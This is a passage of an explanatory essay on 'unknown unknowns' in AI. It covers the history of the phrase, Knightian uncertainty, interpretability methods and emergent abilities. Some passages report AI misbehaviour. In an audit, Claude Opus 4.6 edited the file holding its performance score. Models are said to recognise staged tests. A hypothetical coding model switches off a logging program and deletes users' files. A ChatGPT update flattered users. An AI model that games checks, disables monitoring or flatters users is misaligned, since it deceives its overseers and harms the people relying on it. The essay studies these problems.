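# Unknown unknowns in AI: do developers and researchers understand the limits of the systems they build?

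## What is an unknown unknown, and how does it differ from a known risk?

An unknown unknown is a danger or behaviour that a particular person or organisation has not thought of, and so neither tests for nor assigns a probability to. A known risk is a danger that somebody has identified and can assign a probability to, such as a tyre bursting on a given journey. American defence engineers and officials popularised the terms while building new weapons and aircraft. The terms have since spread to artificial intelligence, particularly to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their developers learn much of what these models do only by running them.

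Suppose a developer, meaning the company that trains a model, is about to release one that writes computer code and runs it on customers' machines. People usually sort knowledge and ignorance into four categories, and this example includes all four.

| Cell | The coding model |
| --- | --- |
| Known known | In tests, 2 of every 100 programs that the model writes contain a security flaw. |
| Known unknown | The developer has seen the model delete files that a user wanted to keep. It has not measured how often this happens on machines full of old work. |
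| Unknown unknown | When two copies of the model share a machine, each treats the other's changes as errors and undoes them, until the customer's work is gone. Nobody at the developer has imagined two copies meeting, so no test involves two copies. |
| Unknown known | A contractor saw an early version switch off a logging program that slowed it down. She filed a bug report, which the executives who approve the release never read. |

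Nobody can give an example of their own unknown unknowns, because naming a danger requires having thought of it. Anyone who has read the table has now thought of two copies meeting, so for that reader the danger belongs in the row above.

A known known is a fact that people have established well enough to act on, and how well they must establish it depends on the use. In *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) give the example of a watch that runs three minutes slow. Its owner knows the time well enough for most purposes, but not if a bomb is about to go off. Likewise, a flaw rate measured on small test programs may be good enough for a hobbyist's website but not for a hospital.

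A known unknown is a question that somebody has recognised but not answered. Faulkner and colleagues add that the person must have the gap in mind when making a decision. If an engineer has a doubt in March and forgets it by June, it does not affect what she does in June. An unknown unknown is a question that nobody has recognised. A false belief can have the same effect, because a developer that wrongly believes a safeguard works sees no gap to investigate. An unknown known is something that someone in an organisation or field knows but that the decision-makers do not know or do not use. The decision-makers are the executives, boards, regulators or ministers who can release, restrict or stop a system.

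### How developers make, test and release a model

The models discussed here are mostly large language models. A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers and a fixed arithmetic procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Programmers write the procedure, but the numbers start out random and are set by training. A training program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the actual one, and computes a penalty. If the model gave the correct fragment a probability p, the penalty is usually −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In a later stage, people or automatic graders score the model's answers and actions,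 and the program adjusts the numbers to favor whatever scored well.

No line of code in the fictitious coding model specifies when it may delete a file. The developer chose the training text, the scoring and the size of the model, and must then find out what those choices produced by running evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or tends to do, usually before release. Evaluations include elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, because a clumsy test may miss an ability that a determined user would find. The developer then adds safeguards, decides who gets access and on what terms, and publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The doubt that remains after testing and mitigation is called residual uncertainty.

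*Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026), a comparison of language models, summarises how Anthropic evaluated and released two of its models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic evaluated safeguards, cybersecurity, safety when the model acts on its own over many steps, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend), model welfare, and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by a trick). It released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 standard. It released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under the less strict Level 2 because that model's abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters fell below the Level 3 thresholds. Each area on the list of evaluations was a concern that somebody already had. Testers may come across other things along the way, but they can't use the list to work out where to look for them.

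### Where the phrase comes from

The idea was familiar to engineers by the 1950s and common in American defence procurement by the late 1960s. In 1968 Lieutenant General William B. Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Hudson Drake, of the manufacturer North American Rockwell, drew a similar distinction that year in a study sponsored by the aerospace industry's trade association. According to the historical office of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Drake argued that a contractor knows about some problems and believes it can solve them, so it can estimate their cost fairly precisely. It also faces "unanticipated unknowns", whose cost it cannot estimate at all. On the C-5A transport aircraft, for instance, brakes of carbon or alloy steel proved inadequate, and engineers had to develop new ones out of beryllium. Drake held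 that no existing procedure could find such problems before the parties signed a development contract, and every project the association reviewed had needed substantial technical changes after that point.

By 1971 the defence industry had nicknamed unknown unknowns "unk-unks". Gilbert Fitzhugh, who had chaired a presidential panel on defence, told a Senate committee that research engineers can plan for some unknowns, but that the surprises are always unk-unks. He thought it should be self-evident that nobody can put a price on an unknown. Acquisition Talk's *You can’t place a price on an unknown* (2021) reprints the passage.

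The contractors had an interest in this argument because it meant nobody was at fault for their overruns. The OSD Historical Office also traces overruns to competition for funds among the armed services and among firms, which regularly produced overly optimistic estimates. An overrun that a realistic estimator would have predicted is not an unk-unk, but the two look much the same from the outside.

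The phrase "unknown unknowns" became famous on 12 February 2002, at a Pentagon press briefing. A reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that no direct link existed. Rumsfeld replied by distinguishing known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and said that the last tend to be the difficult ones. The CNN transcript (2002) also includes a less-quoted exchange that followed. One reporter asked if this was an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld would not say. Another pointed out that the question was whether he knew of evidence, not about anything unknowable.

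That reporter had the stronger point, because whether Iraq was supplying terrorists was a known unknown, a question everyone in the room could state. Yet the worry behind Rumsfeld's answer was sound. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he traces the phrase to a conversation with William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on ballistic missiles in the late 1990s. The commissioners had noticed that when some intelligence briefers lacked information about an activity, they inferred that it had not happened. Some of the missile programmes turned out to be more advanced than the briefers had thought.

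In a later documentary about Rumsfeld, Errol Morris asks him whether one surprise was "a failure of the imagination" or a failure "to look at the intelligence that was available". In *Donald Rumsfeld Revealed*, Danner (2014) calls this the film's most telling question. It separates an unknown unknown from an unknown known, the fourth category, which Rumsfeld left out of his 2002 list.

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek supplied the term "unknown knowns" in *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Torture*, published in 2004 after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. He meant beliefs and practices that people pretend not to know about, and he compared them to the Freudian unconscious. One of his examples can be explained more simply, without the unconscious, since the Pentagon had ignored Red Cross reports of abuse in Iraqi military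 prisons for months. The magazine Aerospace America uses the term in a related sense, for knowledge that exists within an organisation but that nobody there consciously recognises or articulates.

### Risk, uncertainty and chance

Economists drew a related distinction long before. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) set out to explain why profit exists. A business buys labour and materials at fixed prices, then later sells the product at a price it had to guess. If everyone could foresee that price, competition would push up the cost of labour and materials until no profit remained. Profit and loss therefore come from imperfect knowledge of the future. But Knight saw that a business does not need to foresee each event if it knows every possible outcome and can accurately establish the probability of each, because its losses over many ventures then become a fixed cost,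 like rent. He reserved the word "risk" for this case, writing that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all" (quoted in Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda*).

Some arithmetic shows what he meant. Say a shop's chatbot wrongly promises a refund in 1 conversation out of 1,000, and each mistake costs $50. Over a million conversations a year, the shop should expect 1,000 wrong promises, costing $50,000. If the errors are independent of one another, their number has a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32, so in roughly 19 years out of 20 the bill will fall between $47,000 and $53,000. The shop can budget for that. But this range depends on the errors being independent. The same model answers every customer, and if customers share a wording that triggers the refund, the million conversations start to behave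 like a single venture.

The two halves of Knight's condition can fail separately. A developer may be able to name a danger, such as a foreign government stealing the model, but have no defensible way of giving it a probability. Or the danger may not be on the developer's list of possibilities at all. Writers on AI who borrow Knight's term tend to merge these two failures, and then disagree about whether the term refers to known unknowns or unknown unknowns. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) equates risk with known unknowns and Knightian uncertainty with unknown unknowns. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, follows the legal scholar Julia Black in treating risks as known knowns, because people can quantify them, and uncertainties as known unknowns. It is simpler to say that Knightian uncertainty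 covers every danger without a usable probability, which includes all unknown unknowns and many known unknowns.

Fry also argues that some outcomes of AI systems are unknown unknowns, since both the harms and their likelihood are unknown, and that laws such as the European Union's AI Act are wrong to classify them by level of "risk". Her point about probability is fair, but her example, ChaosGPT, is weaker. A developer built this program on OpenAI's GPT-4 a month after the model's launch and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. People can identify deliberate misuse as a danger and test for it, even if they know little about how likely it is.

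Kay (2016), in *Radical uncertainty*, recalls that Milton Friedman disparaged Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty in a 1976 book. Those on Friedman's side argue that people's choices always imply probabilities, even when they have no statistics, because the bets they accept at different prices reveal how likely they think an event is. This is a serious objection for dangers people have already identified, but it does not apply to events nobody has thought of, which economists study as "unawareness".

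Lack of knowledge, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, also differs from chance variation, which they call aleatory uncertainty. Faulkner and colleagues use roulette to illustrate the difference. A European wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel has one more, marked 00. A gambler who knows which wheel is in front of her still cannot predict where the ball will land, because the outcome depends on chance, and studying the wheel would not remove that uncertainty. A gambler who knows both kinds of wheel but has not seen this one lacks knowledge as well. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, she should give 00 a probability of ½ × 1/38, or 1 in 76. She could find out which kind it is by looking at the wheel.

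Suppose someone who knows only European roulette sits down at an American table. She gives each of her 37 numbers a probability of 1/37. These add up to 1, so nothing is left for 00. It is missing from her list because she doesn't know it exists, not because she judged it impossible. Her other probabilities are each slightly too high, since the true figure is 1/38. She will probably learn of 00 by seeing it come up, which takes 38 spins on average.

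The same distinctions apply to testing a model. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A developer can measure that variation by repeating the request. A developer that doesn't know how its model handles some type of request can try one. Neither test helps with the two copies on one machine, because nobody sets up that run.

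### Unknown to whom?

Faulkner and colleagues define an unknown as a gap in a particular individual's knowledge, and the definition extends readily to a team, a company or a field of research. A gambler may not know that a roulette wheel has a 00, for example, but the casino does. The phrase "unknown unknown" therefore means little unless we specify who lacks the knowledge. Rumsfeld called the hijackings of 11 September 2001 perhaps the most horrific unknown unknown that America had experienced. But the hijackers knew about the plan, and whether anyone had thought of such an attack is a separate question for each American agency.

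Whether an AI system's behaviour is an unknown unknown depends on whose knowledge is meant, and there are at least three possibilities. The behaviour may be new to the engineer who encounters it but familiar to a colleague. It may be new to the whole company even though an outside researcher has published a paper on it. Or it may be new to the field, meaning nobody had described it anywhere. The last claim is the strongest and the easiest to refute, since one earlier description is enough. It is also the only one that excuses everybody, because a company could have found out about a behaviour that was already in the published literature.

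Machine-learning researchers use the term more narrowly, for something unknown to the model itself. They mean an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence. For example, a system that reads road signs might report a speed limit with 99 per cent confidence when the camera shows a stop sign with a sticker on it. Because the confidence is high, the error doesn't prompt a check. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term similarly, for a gap that an agent does not know exists. It applies this definition to language models, which make up answers when a question requires them to combine two fields in a way that their training data never did. If the road-sign system's engineers already know that stickers cause errors but haven't measured how often, the error is an unknown unknown for the model and a known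 unknown for its developer.

### Degrees of foresight

People often foresee only part of a danger. They can foresee its kind but not its scale, place or time. The four cells leave out this partial foresight because they treat a danger as either thought of or not. Knight remarked that knowledge is "variable in degree", and that the practical problem may be how much of it people have.

| What somebody foresaw | The question it answers | What it makes possible |
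| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind | What sort of thing could go wrong? | Writing a test for it |
| Scale | How often, how badly, and for how many people? | Deciding how strong the safeguards must be |
| Place | In which system or setting, and at what stage of its use? | Putting the monitoring where it is needed |
| Time | How soon, or with which generation of models? | Being ready before it happens |

The coding model's developer knows that it sometimes deletes files a user wanted. Suppose that three weeks after release, the model wipes the backups of 3,000 customers in one night through a cloud account they all share. The developer had foreseen this kind of event, but it had pictured one user losing a few files on one machine. It was wrong about the scale and the place, and had no expectation about the time. The event therefore falls between an unknown unknown and a risk the developer fully foresaw.

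People can easily claim to have foreseen a kind of failure, because they can define the kind as broadly as they like. "AI systems will do harmful things that their makers did not intend" covers nearly every possible accident, but it would have helped nobody prevent one. A reasonable standard is that a description counts only if an evaluator could have used it to decide what to look for. "The model may delete files" meets that standard, but "The model may behave unexpectedly" is too vague.

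A person may also imagine a possibility and wrongly rule it out, like a gambler who is sure that 12 cannot come up because it has come up three times running. Faulkner and colleagues put such possibilities in a separate cell. If the developer's staff had discussed the shared account and agreed that the model could never reach it, the event would belong in that cell. They would have needed to check their reason for ruling it out rather than imagine more possibilities.

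Hindsight complicates any use of the scale. In *The Black Swan*, Nassim Taleb defines a black swan as a rare, extreme event that people explain afterwards in ways that make it look predictable. Once the backups are gone, for example, an old remark about deleted files can look like a prediction of the loss. The safeguard is to grade only what someone wrote before the event, in its original wording, and to ask who had read it by then.

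## What do developers understand about the models they train?

Understanding a machine can mean knowing how it was made, being able to explain why it did a particular thing, or knowing where it will fail. Having one kind of knowledge does not guarantee the others. A baker can make good bread without being able to explain what yeast does, and a driver may know that her old car stalls on cold mornings without knowing why. People who argue over whether anybody understands AI often mean different things by "understand".

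The fictitious coding model sometimes deletes files its users wanted. Its developer knows in great detail how it made the model, and has the training text, the training program, the graders' scores and a copy of every number in the finished model. It can also run the same request a thousand times and record every step of the arithmetic, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. But if a customer asks why the model deleted a particular folder, the developer can usually only guess. A complete record of the several billion multiplications wouldn't help, because nobody could tell from it what about the folder led the model to delete it, or what change to the request would have prevented the deletion.

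Developers have only patchy knowledge of where their models will fail. For example, a developer can test a model on a set of machines and count how often the model deletes files the user wanted to keep. That rate is a fair forecast for similar machines. But the developer doesn't know what conditions lead to a deletion, so it can't tell which new machines are similar in the ways that matter.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users extravagantly and encourage impulsive acts. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but the fault became apparent only when users reported it. Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, so the example suits its business. Still, OpenAI made the update without knowing how it would change the chatbot's behavior.

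Developers also have a limited understanding of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the only way to find a jailbreak is by trial and error. He added that companies keep models out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because nobody can fully set limits on the errors the models might make.

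### Why a particular answer is hard to explain

Amodei's examples of ordinary software include a food-delivery app. If such an app sends a tip to the wrong driver, a programmer can search for the faulty line of code. No such line causes the coding model's deletions, and nobody specified the method that training would find. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but not the plant's exact shape. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same comparison to reporters in *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

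Developers also can't tell from training alone which of several methods a model has learned. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model may answer "Austin" because it has memorised the whole sentence, or it may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then look up the capital of Texas. Both methods produce the same answer and incur the same training penalty, but they would fail on different questions. For example, a model that had only memorised the sentence would probably fail if Dallas were replaced with a small Texan town.

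To find out which method a model uses, a researcher has to interpret its internal activity, which is also hard. A model contains many units, called neurons, each of which outputs a number as the model processes text. Researchers who studied image-recognition models between 2014 and 2020 found some neurons that each represented one thing, including a car detector that responded to wheels below the body of the car. In language models, however, most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many of them.

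A toy model with two neurons and three concepts shows how this works. It represents "dog" by the neuron values (1, 0), "music" by (−½, √3/2) and "Texas" by (−½, −√3/2). On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. Each concept's score is found by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in that concept's pair and adding the results. A positive score indicates that the concept is active. If only "dog" is active, "dog" scores 1 and the others score −½. If "dog" and "music" are both active, the neuron values add up to (½, √3/2), and the scores are ½ for "dog", ½ for "music" and −1 for "Texas", which is still correct. If all three are active, the values cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost, but this rarely matters as long as few concepts are active at once. Because the first neuron's value changes for each of the three concepts, watching that neuron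 alone doesn't reliably show which one is active.

Real models do this with thousands of neurons, and researchers don't start with a list of the arrows. One tool for recovering the list is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first network's activity using few ingredients. It turns the neuron values x into a list f of ingredient strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the basic training penalty as

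‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where x̂ is the rebuilt version, ‖f‖₀ is the number of ingredients in use and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against using many. Researchers then look at passages of text that activate each ingredient and try to name what the passages have in common. They call an ingredient with a recognisable meaning a feature. One feature that Amodei mentions stands for "genres of music that express discontent".

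A sparse autoencoder does not need a researcher to specify a concept in advance, so it might find one that nobody had thought to ask about, provided someone reads the result. A probe is a simpler tool for detecting a single concept that a researcher has already chosen. It can resolve a known unknown, such as whether a model's activity represents that a file is a backup.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Amodei calls a medium-sized commercial model. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean the researchers had found about 3 per cent at most. But the billion is a guess, and the researchers can't know what share they found because no method gives the actual total.

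### What interpretability has explained so far

A list of a model's features doesn't show how they work together. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, therefore also trace the connections between features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, removed the connections that made little difference, and grouped related features by hand. The substitute doesn't match the original perfectly, so the graph is only a hypothesis. They tested it by suppressing or strengthening the features in the original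 model and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

For the Dallas question, they found that the model does take the two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the activity for "Texas" with the activity for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct association with Dallas alongside the two steps.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Anthropic's researchers wrongly expected their model to write a rhyming couplet by improvising each line and finding a rhyme at the end. In the case they studied most closely, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model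 had not planned in the others or whether their tool had missed it.

One of their explanations also helps predict where the model will fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to respond by default that it cannot answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress that default. In one case the model invented a paper for an author whose name it recognised, apparently because the name suppressed the default even though the model had no paper to recall. If that explanation holds generally, testers should look for made-up claims more among people who are known but not well documented than among complete strangers. The developer of the file-deleting model lacks this kind of knowledge.

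Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say the figure is hard to quantify. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Their substitute model leaves part of the original's computation unexplained on every prompt. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves from one word to another, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Each graph covers only one prompt, and the same mechanism may not operate on the next.

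On safety, the researchers warn that there is "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss an important computation. Failing to find a problem with it should therefore lower suspicion only a little. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a specific hidden fault, and that her method would reveal the fault one time in four if it were there. The one in four is invented for this example, and the researchers' own figure of a quarter refers to prompts, not faults. If she finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9), or about 7.7 per cent. With a method that revealed the fault nine times in ten, it would fall to about 1.1 per cent.

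Outsiders can't repeat this work on Claude because Anthropic keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, private. Google DeepMind publishes the weights of its Gemma models, and Gemma Scope 2 is a set of tools for studying those models. VandeHei and Allen report that DeepMind released it in December 2025 and that it was then the largest open set of its kind. McDougall and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity, for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. They also trained transcoders, which imitate the computation a layer performs, for every layer of the same models.

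The release offers less for studying computations that run across many layers. Anthropic's substitute model was a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can affect every later layer. McDougall and colleagues trained such a tool only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Much of the problem is size, because the tool has to connect every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples it. For the three larger models, the multi-layer tools cover only four selected layers. DeepMind hopes that researchers will use the release to find differences between the reasoning a model writes down and its internal state. Most of that work is still to be done, and researchers must interpret each dictionary entry before they can use it in an explanation. Outsiders who want to trace a computation through every layer have to use a model with at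 most 1 billion parameters, while the largest in the set has 27 billion.

Anthropic's researchers took a cheaper approach in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which parts of a model's internal activity make it likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They calculated how a tiny change to the activity at one layer would alter the activity at the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They then averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. For layer ℓ, the result is the matrix

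J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

where h_ℓ is the activity at that layer, h_final is the activity at the last layer at the same or a later word, and E stands for the average. When the researchers multiply a layer's activity by this matrix and then by the table the model uses to score its vocabulary, they get a ranked list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix of derivatives.

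The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared partway through the computation. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so several computations used the same pattern.

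One experiment also showed the limits of the lens. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so writing Spanish must rely on activity that the swap did not affect. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the patterns that the lens reads hold a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed those patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero.

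The lens covers a small but important part of the activity and has already proved useful. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output as the model typed the false values. The lens has also detected signs that a model recognizes a test as staged, which complicates any evaluation.

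Gurnee and colleagues nonetheless don't claim that watching these patterns is enough to catch a dangerous model. A harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might run as automatically as the Spanish did and never appear on the lens. The method can also miss ideas that have no single-word name, and it doesn't show how the words it lists, such as "spider" and "legs", relate to each other. The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists, including most of those from roughly the first third of the layers. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter this part of the model's activity, and they can't predict whether the model will use this part for any given task.

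Outsiders have checked some of this. Anthropic published its code and invited comments from experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model. But the evidence about Claude itself still comes mainly from Anthropic's own experiments.

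### What developers admit

The best-known admission by a developer is in Amodei's April 2025 essay. He wrote, "We do not understand how our own AI creations work", and called this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Elsewhere in the essay he says more exactly that nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why a model chooses one word over another. In a footnote he lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and human brain development. He was talking about explaining a model's answers, and did not deny that developers know how they make their models.

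He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic's goal, he said, was to detect "most model problems" by 2027. The limitations that Gurnee and colleagues listed in July 2026 suggest that the company was still far from that goal.

VandeHei and Allen quote two statements made on 1 September 2026 by people at rival developers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a preview of the model GPT-6 Astra that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". He was talking about effects on the world. Nobody fully understood the consequences of the car or the telephone either, so his remark is weak evidence about what OpenAI knows of its models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that "alignment auditing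 is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would require new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. His remark is more relevant to whether developers know where their models will fail, because his job is to find faults before users do.

These executives have interests in what they say. An executive who calls his product too powerful to understand is also advertising it. Amodei used his essay to argue for limits on chip exports to China, and he wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. The research papers are better evidence than the executives' remarks because they report specific failures of methods, including some that the researchers invented themselves.

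In a 2026 editorial in the journal *Science*, the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West warn that, in the longer term and without sustained effort, people may come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, 2026). According to Pettersen, they fear that AI systems will increasingly learn which fears and needs shape people's preferences while people understand less and less about the systems. The warning leaves open how much understanding would be adequate. Pettersen suggests a modest standard under which people need not follow every detail of a system but should be able to find out what information an assessment rests on, how uncertain it is and who is responsible if it does harm.

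### Do people need an explanation if they have good predictions?

The best-known argument that developers don't need to explain how their models work comes from medicine. As Meyer points out in *That Unsettling Feeling When AI Works but We Don't Understand Why*, James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit cured scurvy, but nearly two centuries passed before anyone identified vitamin C as the reason. Similarly, the Wright brothers chose their wings with the help of measurements in a home-made wind tunnel and flew in 1903, but Ludwig Prandtl didn't publish his mathematical theory of the wing until 1918. Sailors and pilots needed to know what worked and when it stopped working, and they could learn that from trials. On this view, a developer knows enough if it measures its model's failures carefully and limits the model's use accordingly, even if it can't explain a single answer. Calling the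 model a mystery would then overstate the problem, because the developer lacks only one kind of understanding.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a related point about scientific models that learn to predict, for example, the properties of chemical compounds (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He says these are "not necessarily models that explain anything", but that their predictions can be accurate enough to use and much faster to compute than those of a traditional theory. A chemist can check such a prediction in the laboratory before anyone relies on it, but a user who gives a coding model access to her files may learn of an error only after losing them. LeCun's point therefore supports using unexplained models where someone can check the result first, but extending it to models that act on their own would require a further argument.

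Others doubt that developers have to accept the trade. The researcher Bryon Aragam, quoted in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, says it is possible to build the biggest and deepest neural network with interpretability "baked in from the beginning". If he is right, developers could have chosen a more intelligible design, but the models they have already built would be no easier to explain.

The later history of scurvy shows how relying on prediction can go wrong. In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, believing they worked equally well. Lime juice contains much less vitamin C, but steamships had made voyages shorter, so few people noticed the difference until scurvy broke out on the British Arctic Expedition of 1875–76. The navy had good evidence that lemons worked, but because it didn't know why, it couldn't tell that switching to limes would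 matter.

Developers test each new model, but what users learned from the old one may not carry over. A drug in its tenth year on the market is the same molecule that patients took in the trials, and airlines fly one type of aircraft for decades, so evidence about their faults accumulates. AI models can change much faster. Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after the model's release, and Anthropic has since brought out Claude Haiku 4.5. A product's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025.

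Aircraft also show that a test can mislead people who don't understand the mechanism behind the result. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in flight in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had cracked their cabins. De Havilland had put a section of cabin through many thousands of pressure cycles without trouble. But its engineers had earlier subjected that section to a much higher pressure, which made the metal more resistant to cracking, so the test overstated how long cabins would last in service.

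A popular model handles more requests in a day than a drug trial has patients, so common and visible faults appear quickly. Successive models also share much of their design and training, so experience with one is at least some guide to the next. The comparison with medicines and aircraft therefore holds fairly well for everyday errors that users notice and report. It is much weaker for rare faults and for faults that nobody can see from the outside, because a developer may replace the model before gaining enough experience with it to find them.

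An explanation could help with those faults if it also applied to new models, as knowing about vitamin C would have helped the navy choose between lemons and limes, but researchers can't yet count on that. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms they found operate beyond their examples but cannot guarantee it, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the patterns they found vary with a model's size. For now, developers have to check whether an explanation of an old model still applies to each new one.

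## How often are developers and researchers surprised by their own systems?

Before training a new model, developers can predict its average error on ordinary text very accurately, but they are much worse at predicting what it will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) called this combination paradoxical in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, and most later research on surprise in AI starts from this contrast.

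The average error, or loss, is the training penalty −log p averaged over a large body of text. When developers increase model size, the amount of text and the amount of computing together, the loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The formula is L = aC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and a and b are constants that researchers measure. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A developer can therefore train a few small models and extend the line through their losses to predict the loss of a model trained with a hundred times the computing. Ganguli and colleagues think this is one reason companies are willing to pay for large models.

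The line does not show which abilities come with the lower loss. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8 per cent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 per cent. On a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25 per cent, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where a single day is harder to predict than a season's average.

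### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

Suppose a model completes a 30-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes on different steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p³⁰. The table shows six imaginary models, each larger than the one before and making half as many mistakes per step.

| Model | Steps done correctly | Penalty per step (−log p) | Whole tasks completed |
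| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68% | 0.386 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.174 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 92% | 0.083 | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.041 | 29% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.020 | 55% |
| 6 | 99% | 0.010 | 74% |

The penalty roughly halves from each model to the next, with no sudden change between models 2 and 4. But somebody who counts only completed tasks sees almost no ability in the first two models and useful ability in the fourth. Somebody who had measured single steps in models 1 to 3 could have extended the pattern to predict model 4's score of 0.96³⁰, or 29 per cent. They would have needed to know that the task mattered, that it had 30 steps, and that the steps were about equally hard.

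### The dispute over emergent abilities

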